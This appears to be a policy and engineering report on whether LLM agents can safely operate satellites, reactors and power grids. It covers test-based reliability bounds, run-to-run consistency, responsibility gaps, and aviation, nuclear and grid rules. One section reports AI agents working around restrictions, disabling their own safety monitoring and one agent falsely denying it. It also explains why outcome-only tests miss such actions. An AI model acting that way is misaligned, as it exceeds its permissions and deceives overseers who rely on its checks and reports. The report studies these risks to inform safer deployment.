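The 3/*n* rule can greatly underestimate the failure rate when tests repeat the same fault types. Suppose an agent always handles 95% of fault types correctly and always fails on the other 5%. If testers pick ten fault types at random and run each one 300 times, there is a 60% chance that all 3,000 runs succeed. The rule would then put the failure rate below 0.1%, when it is really 5%.

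SpaceHMchat's 85,000 fault-finding samples, for example, covered only 17 types of fault. Even if the model scored perfectly on all 17, the upper bound on the share of other fault types it would get wrong would be 16%. That bound assumes the 17 types were drawn at random from everything that can go wrong in orbit, which is impossible for a list of known faults.

An agent can also give different answers to the same input. Developers can turn off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, but small differences remain because servers round numbers in a different order when they are busy. Most of these differences are harmless, but in a task with many steps, one different choice early on can change what the agent does next.

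Model updates cause a more practical problem, because a clean record applies only to one combination of model, instructions and tools, and has to start again from zero with each new version. Operators can freeze a model they have downloaded, but if they rent one over the internet they may have to update on the supplier's schedule. One way around this is to use the language model only during development, as in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 developed a docking controller. Changing the language model later would not affect the evidence about the finished controller.

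Copies of the same agent share all of its blind spots, so they can fail together, whereas circuit breakers on different satellites wear out at different times and usually fail one by one. A solar storm can disturb sensors on thousands of satellites in the same hour, and an agent that misreads the pattern will misread it on all of them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this kind of shared failure "monoculture collapse" and include agents built on similar models in their definition. Asking a second language model to check the first may therefore add less safety than it seems to. Similarly, the 27 program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment protected against each other's errors less than one would expect from their having been written independently.

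### How consistent agents were in 2026

Most published scores come from a single run of each test, a practice that *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes. Researchers who repeat the runs report two figures: pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly solve a problem at least once in ten attempts (pass@10), but it has only a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten (pass^10). Pass@k is useful to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but a flight director needs to know pass^k.

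The broadest measurements come from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran every task five times, reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Tool failures rarely hurt the agents' performance, but rewording the instructions made several of them noticeably worse on open-ended tasks.

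OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 show the pattern on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. The figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency (1 = same result every time) | 0.795 | 0.829 |
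| Confidence higher for a success than for a failure (0.5 = chance) | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Accuracy improved by 19 points, but consistency hardly changed. The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. A score of 0.829 over 26 tasks corresponds to roughly five to seven tasks on which some runs succeeded and others failed. Princeton's *Agent* overview for GPT-5.5 gives an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, which tests web research and the use of several kinds of tool, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench.

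The third row matters most when the agent is meant to act alone on easy cases and ask a person about hard ones. That only works if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. GPT-5.5 was more confident in a success than in a failure 72% of the time, which is better than GPT-5.2 but would still let many confident mistakes through. The last row is less informative, because the gap between the models is about one point on 26 tasks and another language model did the judging.

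Newer models give a more hopeful result on a task closer to satellite operations. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, gave agents the measurements and logs from 90 faults in cloud computing systems and asked which component had caused each one. They ran two general-purpose agents three times each. With the cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, the agents were inconsistent on 32–36% of the faults, solving them in some runs but not in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, they were inconsistent on 7–8%. The share of faults solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so the stronger model mostly helped the agents solve more consistently the faults they could already solve some of the time.

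This is good evidence that better models are less erratic than their predecessors. But the most accurate run in the study, also by GPT-6.1 Sol, got 11% of the faults wrong. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the strongest models on the market, which may do better.

Fixed procedures make software easier to check, which helps with certification, but the same experiments suggest that they may make agents less accurate. On three mid-priced models, agents with built-in procedures named the right component first in 16–53% of cases, compared with 65–77% for simpler set-ups that left the reasoning to the model. In one case, the faulty service stopped receiving requests but raised no errors. The evidence was in another service's logs, and one agent's procedure did not include checking logs. Bi and colleagues did not test any agent with its procedures removed, so other differences between the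 agents may explain part of the gap.

An operator who looks only at an agent's average score can miss inconsistency between runs. In a smaller study, *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 programming scenarios. Its average quality score barely changed from run to run, but it passed 16 of the scenarios in some runs and failed them in others.

In *ARIA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested car entertainment systems, and 25 of 30 repeated runs gave the usual result for their scenario. Most of the other five ended in an error without reaching a verdict. For a satellite, such errors would be much better than conflicting diagnoses, because a run that stops can be handed to a person.

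*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) covers six models and 1,140 recorded runs. When agents used the same tools in the same order on every run, they were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when the order varied. Operators could therefore treat a varying order as a rough warning sign, even when they do not know the right answer. Differences in the details passed to each tool had no significant effect on success, but this may not apply to spacecraft, where one such detail is the number of the battery to reconnect.

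### A language model at the reactor controls

Lee, Roy and colleagues trained a very small language model to move the control rods of a simulated nuclear reactor (*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, 2025). The model, SmolLM2-360M, has 360 million parameters and runs on modest hardware. It receives the current and target power as text and writes six numbers that set how far, when and how fast to move two groups of rods.

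Training had two phases. The model first learned what valid rod commands look like, without power levels attached, and then which commands produce which change in power. When the researchers skipped the first phase, almost every manoeuvre failed. They scored each command by running it in the simulator and checking the power the reactor reached, since several rod movements can give the same result.

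Only 6% of manoeuvres ended within 1% of the target power when the model was trained on 1,000 examples, but 92% did when it was trained on 100,000. The final model came within 5% of the target in 97.4% of 2,000 simulated manoeuvres and never missed by more than 10%.

About 52 of the 2,000 manoeuvres fell outside the band that Lee and colleagues chose as their main criterion, and the other 97.4% stayed within it. None missed by more than 10%, which gives an upper bound of 0.15%, or about one in 670, on the rate of such misses. If a reactor changed power once a day, the test could not rule out a miss that large about every two years.

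All 2,000 runs also began with the rods in the same positions and the reactor in a normal state. Lee and colleagues say their results do not cover faulty sensors, abnormal operation or multi-step manoeuvres. They describe the model as one possible part of a system with separate monitoring and protection, "not as a stand-alone safety solution". Still, the experiment suggests that reliability is much easier to measure for a small frozen model with a narrow task and a fast simulator than for a general-purpose agent. A serious test would use the same method with three million runs, varied starting conditions and deliberate faults.

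### When the agent does something else

All of these results measure how often an agent completes its assigned task. They are less informative about what else it might do along the way. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

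In the same month, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

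Neither company was operating a spacecraft or a reactor, and these disclosures do not show how often such behaviour occurs, but they do expose a gap in the evidence from tests that check only the outcome. If an agent restored a battery by disabling the program that had blocked its command, a test that checked only the battery would record a success. A safety case that relied on that program would lose its main support, because the program's failures would no longer be independent of the agent's mistakes.

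Testers can look for this by recording every action and scoring it against a list of forbidden ones, as Rabanser and colleagues did for airline refunds. Engineers can also put the blocking program on a separate computer that the agent cannot change. The safety argument then depends much more on that separation, which engineers can inspect, than on predicting what the agent will try.

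## Can responsibility for an operation pass from people to an AI agent?

Suppose an LLM agent reconnects the stopped battery into a short circuit without asking anyone, and the operator loses the satellite. "Who is responsible?" can then mean several things.

| Kind of responsibility | What it asks | Who bears it for the lost satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What brought the loss about? | The short circuit, the agent's command, and the people who gave the agent access to the switch |
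| Moral | Who owes an explanation, and does anyone deserve blame? | Philosophers disagree |
| Professional | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The flight director, or whoever cleared the agent for use |
| Legal | Who must pay or face a penalty? | The operating company, or a government if the satellite harms another country |

Software can carry causal responsibility. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces it using Promise Theory, the study of intended outcomes in systems of independent parts, and applies the same analysis to people, animals and AI agents. But something can cause a loss without being expected to explain it, as a solar storm can. The dispute is over whether software can also carry the other three kinds of responsibility.

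Moral responsibility also has separate parts, and a person can have some without others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguished four ways AI can weaken it. There may be nobody whom others can fairly blame. People may be unable to explain decisions they made with the system, and the public may get no explanation from an official body. The people who build or run the system may stop feeling obliged to prevent harm. Having a controller approve every command would give the public someone to question, but that controller might still not feel obliged to check the commands.

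### The argument for keeping a person in control

Di and colleagues call responsibility for a satellite's power system "non-transferable" without arguing for it. The most natural argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When an operation goes wrong, someone must answer for the outcome.
2. An AI model cannot be that someone, because nobody can punish it or give it a licence.
3. People can fairly answer only for what they knew about and could control.
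4. So a person must keep control of the operation.

Ruling out every fully autonomous agent requires a separate argument that people must approve each consequential command, not just have control. The premises are also insecure, because each is true of only some kinds of responsibility.

### Must someone always answer?

People already accept some losses for which nobody is held responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagined a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. The vehicle falls into a hole because a sandstorm hides the ground and signals arrive late. Neither the technician nor anyone else is to blame. Society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. An operator could treat a lost satellite in the same way, provided the loss harmed nobody else.

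Space law is stricter about harm to others. The main rules are in two treaties, reprinted in *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space* (United Nations, 2002). Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies. A company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. Article VII makes a state liable for damage a space object causes to other countries if that state launched the object, paid for the launch or provided the launch site. Under Article VIII, the state that registered a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it.

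Article VII does not explicitly require fault, and its relation to Article VI is unclear, according to the legal commentary *Outer Space Liability for Damages*. The 1972 Liability Convention is more exact. If a satellite damages something on the ground or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if nobody was at fault, except to the extent that the victim's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. If the satellite damages another country's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state must pay only if it was at fault, or if "persons for whom it is responsible" were.

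The agent's mistake with the battery could therefore have different legal outcomes, depending on the damage. If the dead satellite later falls on a house abroad, the launching state pays, whether or not a person approved the command. If the satellite only stops working, nobody has a claim under the Convention, because it does not cover damage a state causes to itself or its own nationals.

The third outcome, in which the satellite loses power, cannot steer and hits another country's spacecraft, is the difficult one. The victim's government has to show fault, which the Convention does not define. If "persons" excludes software, the government would have to find a human mistake behind the agent's, such as giving it access to the switch without enough testing. If everyone involved had taken reasonable care, the victim might get nothing. Under the Convention's text, it could be argued either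 that removing the person who approves commands makes fault harder to prove or that the removal is itself evidence of fault.

These treaties hold a government responsible for a private company's operations and require it to supervise the company, but they do not specify how. Article VI requires a state to supervise an operator, not a controller to supervise a satellite. "Control" in Article VIII cannot mean approving commands, because the article also applies to dead satellites, which cannot receive any. A government could make approval of each command a condition of authorising a mission, but the treaties do not oblige it to.

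The first premise is therefore true of who pays for damage on the ground, which the law specifies in advance, but not of who is to blame. The Convention can make a state pay for an accident that was nobody's fault.

### Can a model hold a licence or take a punishment?

Nuclear power has the clearest rules about who may act. With certain exceptions, 10 CFR 50.54 forbids US reactor licence holders to let anyone but a licensed operator manipulate the controls. The regulations define an operator as an individual, and define controls narrowly as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, a measure of whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away.

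Operators cannot hand the job to someone else, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conditions of licenses*, neither the licence nor any right under it "may be assigned or otherwise transferred". In these laws, this rule comes closest to the non-transferable responsibility that Di and colleagues have in mind. To stay active at a power reactor, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Someone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also need a medical examination every two years, regular requalification and drug tests.

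No AI model could meet these conditions, so nobody can license one under the present rules. But many of the conditions exist because people get ill and forget things. A regulator could write equivalents for software, such as a new examination after every update and a licence for one plant only, so future rules may allow it.

The present rules already allow machines to make some safety decisions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, part of a separate set of rules for commercial nuclear plants, repeats the ban on unlicensed people at the controls. It also covers load following, in which a reactor's output rises and falls with demand from the grid. A licensed operator, an automatic protection system, or an automated control system must be able to refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. The rule leaves open whether a language model that moves control rods,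 like the one Lee and colleagues trained in simulation, would count as an automated control system or as an unlicensed operator.

In an emergency, however, breaking a condition of the plant's licence may be the only obvious way to protect the public. A senior or generally licensed operator, or in some cases a certified fuel handler, must then approve the action before anyone takes it. This legally required approval gate applies to departures from the rules, not to every action.

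The same rules have lighter licensing requirements for "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, where limiting an accident does not depend on operators. *Generally licensed reactor operators*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, automatically grants a general licence to employees whose jobs may involve the controls of such a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can still punish an individual by suspending that person's licence, for example for wilfully breaking a rule.

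*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on AI agents and criminal law, argues that the law cannot hold an AI responsible because an AI lacks legal personhood and the necessary intent or capacity. But *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies create legal persons whenever they find it useful. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it did, because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. This doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could likewise seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software.

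Leibo and colleagues have in mind an agent that pays for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Letting victims sue the agent is a good solution when it has no owner, but a satellite normally has an operator that a court can find and a launching state that is liable for damage. Suing a satellite's agent would either take the operator's money indirectly or limit victims to whatever funds the operator had chosen to give the agent.

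Other proposals give an agent duties without making it a person. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the legal literature, describes "law-following AIs" that would refuse an illegal order even from their own principal, the person or company they act for. It also describes Lior's argument that principals should be strictly liable for what their agents do, where the developer and deployer could both be principals. The two proposals could be combined for a satellite, so that the agent would have a duty to refuse commands outside its permission and the company would pay if the agent failed to refuse them.

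Moral responsibility is harder to create by legislation. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models cannot bear it, because generating a probable next word is different from making a commitment and standing by it. The argument relies heavily on how the models work internally. Compatibilists, who believe people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary physical causes, would want more than a description of the mechanism.

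A more practical reason for doubt is that punishing an AI agent would not serve the same purposes as punishing a person. The threat of losing a licence makes an operator more careful, and losing it gives the people who were harmed some recognition. Deleting or retraining a model may prevent the next accident, but it is a repair, like replacing a faulty valve, and does not hold the model to account.

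### Blame without control

Matthias's responsibility gap rests on the third premise, that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they knew about and could control. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by describing how the machine will behave. If someone burns down their house with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do.

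Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The user gave no wrong command, and the maker chose a suitable program and wrote it correctly. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional mistakes are expected even when it works as intended. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible.

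An LLM agent in a control room only partly fits this description. An operator can freeze the model so that it stops learning, but its behaviour remains hard to predict and many people shape it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes this as a problem of "many hands". One person writes the agent's standing instructions and another gives it a task, while the model's own output, its tools and other agents also affect what happens. According to the paper, the responsibility gap arises because none of these people has complete control.

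But nobody has complete control over a circuit breaker or a junior engineer either, and people are still responsible for both. Whoever deploys an agent needs to know enough to judge that deploying it is reasonable. Similarly, Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. An operator who gives an untested agent access to a satellite has made a blameworthy decision before the agent does anything.

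In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI creates too many responsible people instead of too few. He starts with the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through pure bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an acknowledgement, an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener's explanation is that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they met that obligation.

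An accident with a self-driving lorry would then involve software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users, many of whom might have to answer for it. An accident with a satellite agent would involve a similar list of people. Kiener acknowledges that his argument is not conclusive, and some philosophers, such as Shoemaker, deny that the unlucky driver is answerable at all. Even if Kiener is right, a dozen people who each owe a partial answer may be of little use to someone who wants to know why the satellite failed. He accepts that having so many answerable people is difficult to deal with in practice.

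The third premise therefore holds for blame, but not for payment or, if Kiener is right, for owing an explanation.

In practice, people are also blamed for failures they had only limited control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studies several well-known accidents involving automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009, and the press coverage that followed. The paper calls a person blamed in this way a moral crumple zone, because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the driver.

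Approval gates can create moral crumple zones. When a flight controller has too little time to check a diagnosis, their approval adds almost no control. If the satellite then fails, the log will still show that they authorised the command. By the third premise, the controller can't fairly be blamed, so the responsibility gap remains even though the log makes them appear responsible.

Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) raise the same concern about LLM agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They quote OpenAI's assurance to users, "you're always in control", from its announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT. They object that users often lack the knowledge, visibility and authority that control requires, and risk becoming "liability sponges". They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility.

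Matthias noticed a related problem with software that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could close the responsibility gap by confirming every diagnosis, but hospitals would use the software precisely where they had no expert. SpaceHMchat has a milder version of this problem, because the less its junior users understand a diagnosis, the weaker the claim that they are responsible for it.

Aviation law tries to prevent the mismatch by giving both responsibility and authority to the same person. The US regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes the pilot "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and "the final authority" over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary, but must report this in writing if the regulator asks.

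While there is a pilot in command, the rule does not allow any other person or software to have final authority. It does allow an autopilot to fly without the pilot approving each movement of the controls. Airline rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also make the airline responsible for operational control and the pilot in command responsible for the safety of passengers, crew and cargo during the flight. But a pilot with final legal authority may still lack the time or information to use it, and a regulation can't provide either.

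### What kind of control is enough?

If a person can approve an action without really controlling it, the argument's conclusion needs a better account of control. The most influential account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) rejects the idea that being "in the loop" is enough for control, since a person in the loop might only press a button when a light comes on. It proposes two conditions instead, tracking and tracing.

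A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that matter for those reasons, and would respond differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. The classifier gave good results but failed when shown a husky in the snow.

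A battery agent could fail in the same way. One agent might reconnect a battery because its current is zero, and another because the evidence shows that the battery is healthy. Both would correctly reconnect the battery after each of a hundred false trips. Only the second would leave it disconnected after a short circuit, as the flight director wants. A person who approved all hundred commands might not have noticed the difference.

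The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which no one does both. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a gap in responsibility even though everyone acts in good faith.

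Neither condition requires control at the moment of action. Asaro and others argue that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replies that careful planning can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, but doubt that existing military procedures give commanders the understanding they would need.

They also discuss aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which steer an aircraft away from danger in a split second. Pilots normally defer to the system, though they can override it. If it fails, the person responsible may be a pilot who skipped a preflight check, or an engineer or inspector on whom the pilot reasonably relied. Similarly, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink.

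The account gives engineers limited guidance because it sets no threshold for how reliably a system must respond to human reasons and leaves open whose reasons count. It also concerns control rather than good conduct, so a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. It does show that approval of each command is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a later paper on the same theory, adds that a person's presence is least likely to help when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human ability. A constellation of thousands of satellites could easily be such a system.

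### An organisation that accepts the liability

The strongest objection to the argument is that organisations can answer for machines without involving a person in each decision. A satellite company could promise to answer for everything its agent does, buy insurance and remove the approval gate. Unlike the agent, the company has assets and is a legal person. Removing the gate would not reduce the compensation owed to victims on the ground, because the launching state would be liable either way.

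In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi argues that requiring people to approve every AI decision in pilotless air taxis would defeat the purpose of automation and could itself be dangerous. Yi proposes that regulators and operators instead sort decisions into those a machine may take, those a person must confirm, and emergency decisions that a machine may take and people review afterwards.

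One reply is that holding someone responsible has purposes beyond payment. Money cannot replace a person, and a company that can afford its accidents may keep having them. Criminal law can deter this, but it usually requires knowledge or intent, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that courts will find it hard to convict people who lacked real control. This problem is serious for a reactor or an air taxi but much less so for an uncrewed satellite, because money can replace the satellite and the company that takes the risk also suffers most of the loss.

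According to Passi and Singh, people who rely on a seat belt or a sensor delegate an action, whereas people who give an agent a goal delegate discretion, because the agent also decides how to reach it. A company that accepts liability for its circuit breakers knows everything they can do. If it accepts liability for a general-purpose agent, it becomes liable for choices that it cannot list and its insurer cannot easily price. The company can reduce this problem by limiting the agent's discretion. For example, an agent that can only reconnect batteries leaves much less to insure than one with access to the whole command system.

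The gap can also remain inside a company that has made such a promise. The engineers who know the agent's weaknesses may assume that mission control is watching, while mission control assumes that the engineers have tested everything. The tracing condition requires a particular person who understands the agent and accepts responsibility for its actions. Yi adds that this person needs the information, competence, time and technical means to influence what the system does. A company could meet these requirements by naming someone who decides what the agent may do and can withdraw its permission, without having to approve each command.

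The objection therefore succeeds for routine actions on an uncrewed satellite, as long as the company knows roughly what risk it is accepting, but it is weaker when the agent has to improvise. The rules for pilots and reactor operators allow machines to do much of the routine work, but reserve for a person the decision to break the rules in an emergency. The space treaties contain no equivalent rule for satellite operators. Operators still have a similar reason to require a person's approval when a fault occurs that they had not planned for, because nobody could have accepted responsibility in advance for a choice nobody had considered.

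## What do the rules in aviation, nuclear power and electricity supply require?

Most texts specifically about AI in these industries are proposals or advice. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, but its rules on human oversight will not apply to control rooms until December 2027. For now, the firmest limits on an LLM agent come from older rules about who must be on duty in a cockpit or control room, though these were not written with language models in mind.

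### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into four levels by how much the person using it still does. EASA (2026) described them in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026. The right-hand column shows the closest arrangement from the battery example for each level.

| Level | What the AI does | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Person alone, with ordinary software |
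| 1. Assistance | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Copilot with approval |
| 2. Cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Agent under watch |
| 3. Advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Agent alone |

Approval is therefore needed at Level 1 but not from Level 2 upward. The scale comes from a roadmap that EASA published in May 2023, a plan for research and future rules, and it neither forbids nor permits the higher levels.

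EASA's March 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2 and describes Level 2 systems as ones that "automatically take decisions under human oversight". On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft that extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the human user is elsewhere or not present at all. The agency took comments until 12 August and calls the draft a "vector of exploration".

EASA's formal rulemaking has not gone that far. On 10 November 2025 the agency published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The notice covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not published its responses, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA had also not yet published a second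 proposal, which will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation.

EASA's specifications would require developers to prove, before anyone relies on their system, that it performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions they say it can handle. The evidence would cover how they chose and labelled the data, how the system copes with disturbances, and how the operator will notice if its performance declines in service. This evidence is much easier to produce for a narrow system than for a general-purpose agent.

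How much evidence EASA wants depends on how much people rely on the AI. EASA suggests that a software tool aviation companies use in their own work may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Human review can replace some of the evidence about the machine, but only if the review is full and independent. A junior operator who approved SpaceHMchat's diagnosis of battery pack 2 after reading only SpaceHMchat's explanation would not have verified it independently.

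EASA also warns regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants them to ask applicants whether the human role is realistic both in normal operation and when things go wrong, and who remains responsible when the automation is advanced.

Developers are mostly staying at the lower levels. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews organise information and compare options, was one of ten finalists that EASA picked from 50 entries for a competition in September 2026. Ryan reports that its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker. Conference attendees voted on the winners, so reaching the final does not show whether the system could be certified.

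#### Flying with fewer pilots

EASA has already had to decide how much evidence is enough to remove a pilot from an airliner's cockpit. From 2021 it studied extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), in which one pilot flies the cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations (SiPOs), in which one pilot handles the whole flight. Rutten, Zon and Roelen assessed the risks for EASA in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (June 2025).

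EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, even the first idea could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. The agency would need more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot airliners, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025).

This finding reflects what EASA could demonstrate, and a different cockpit might change it. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. The federation has an interest in keeping two pilots, but it lists specific risks that EASA's assessment also identified, including workload, fatigue and incapacitation. Incapacitation is especially difficult because if the only pilot at the controls collapses, the aircraft must fly itself until the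 other pilot returns, or until it lands if there is no other. The case for removing a pilot therefore depends on showing that a machine can fly the aircraft alone, at least for a while.

#### The American position

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires at least two pilots on a scheduled airliner (14 CFR 121.385). Its main document on AI, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), is a plan and imposes no duties. The FAA favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterwards, because only the first stays the same as the version engineers tested. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because people must remain responsible for it.

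In June 2026, the FAA and EASA announced that their leaders will regularly review work on flight-deck automation and other subjects (Ryan, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, 2026). The reviews may bring the two agencies' approaches closer, but they do not create a common standard for AI.

### Nuclear power

In the United States, the binding rules are those on licensing reactor operators. They allow automated control systems but do not specify whether an LLM could count as one, even in Part 53 of the federal nuclear regulations, the newer set of rules for commercial plants.

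The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addressed AI more directly in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for the fiscal years 2023 to 2027, published in 2023. The plan contains a scale of autonomy that the NRC calls notional:

| NRC level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1. Insight | Assists people in work that does not affect the plant's safety or control |
| 2. Collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety or control; a person vets them and carries them out |
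| 3. Operation | Decides and acts under human oversight |
| 4. Fully autonomous | Operates the plant without relying on human intervention or oversight |

A system that drafted control-rod movements for an operator to check would be at Level 2. The small language model that Lee and colleagues trained to move the rods of a simulated reactor would be at Level 3 or 4, depending on whether anyone watched it. The NRC expects to scrutinize a system more closely the less it relies on people. The scale does not rule out Level 4, but it comes from a strategic plan, which cannot license a system.

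The NRC's levels do not match EASA's levels for aviation. At the NRC's Level 2, a person carries out the action, while at EASA's Level 2 the machine may act by itself. A supplier who advertises a "Level 2" system could therefore mean either an assistant to a human operator or an agent that can act without human approval.

In September 2024, the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider both the consequences of a failure and the AI's autonomy when choosing safeguards. Under this approach, an AI that plans maintenance paperwork can have considerable freedom, while one that could disturb the reactor's cooling needs far stronger protection. The paper is advice, and developers still have to comply with the law of the country where the plant is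 located.

### Electricity supply

Suppose a storm trips a power line, and an LLM agent in the control room works out that closing a circuit breaker would restore the supply. The agent is right if a branch touched the line and fell away, but if the line is lying across a road, closing the breaker could kill someone. This case is similar to the tripped battery switch, except that a mistake here could harm the public.

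The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid, and they are enforceable in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Its PER-003 standard requires the main control centres to staff their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. Software cannot hold this certification, so an agent could not replace the operator on duty.

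PER-003 does not require that operator to approve every action. Other NERC standards depend on machines acting without approval. When generation falls short and the grid's frequency drops too far, automatic relays disconnect customers within moments, because a person would take too long. A company could comply with PER-003 while its operator sat next to an agent that closed breakers by itself, but it would still have to meet all the other standards.

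NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It treats AI as support for certified operators. The paper has no legal force, so a utility that gave an agent more freedom would not break a rule merely by departing from it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most general law on human oversight of AI. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, gives a stop button as an example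 of a way to stop the system, and adds that overseers need the skills and authority for the job.

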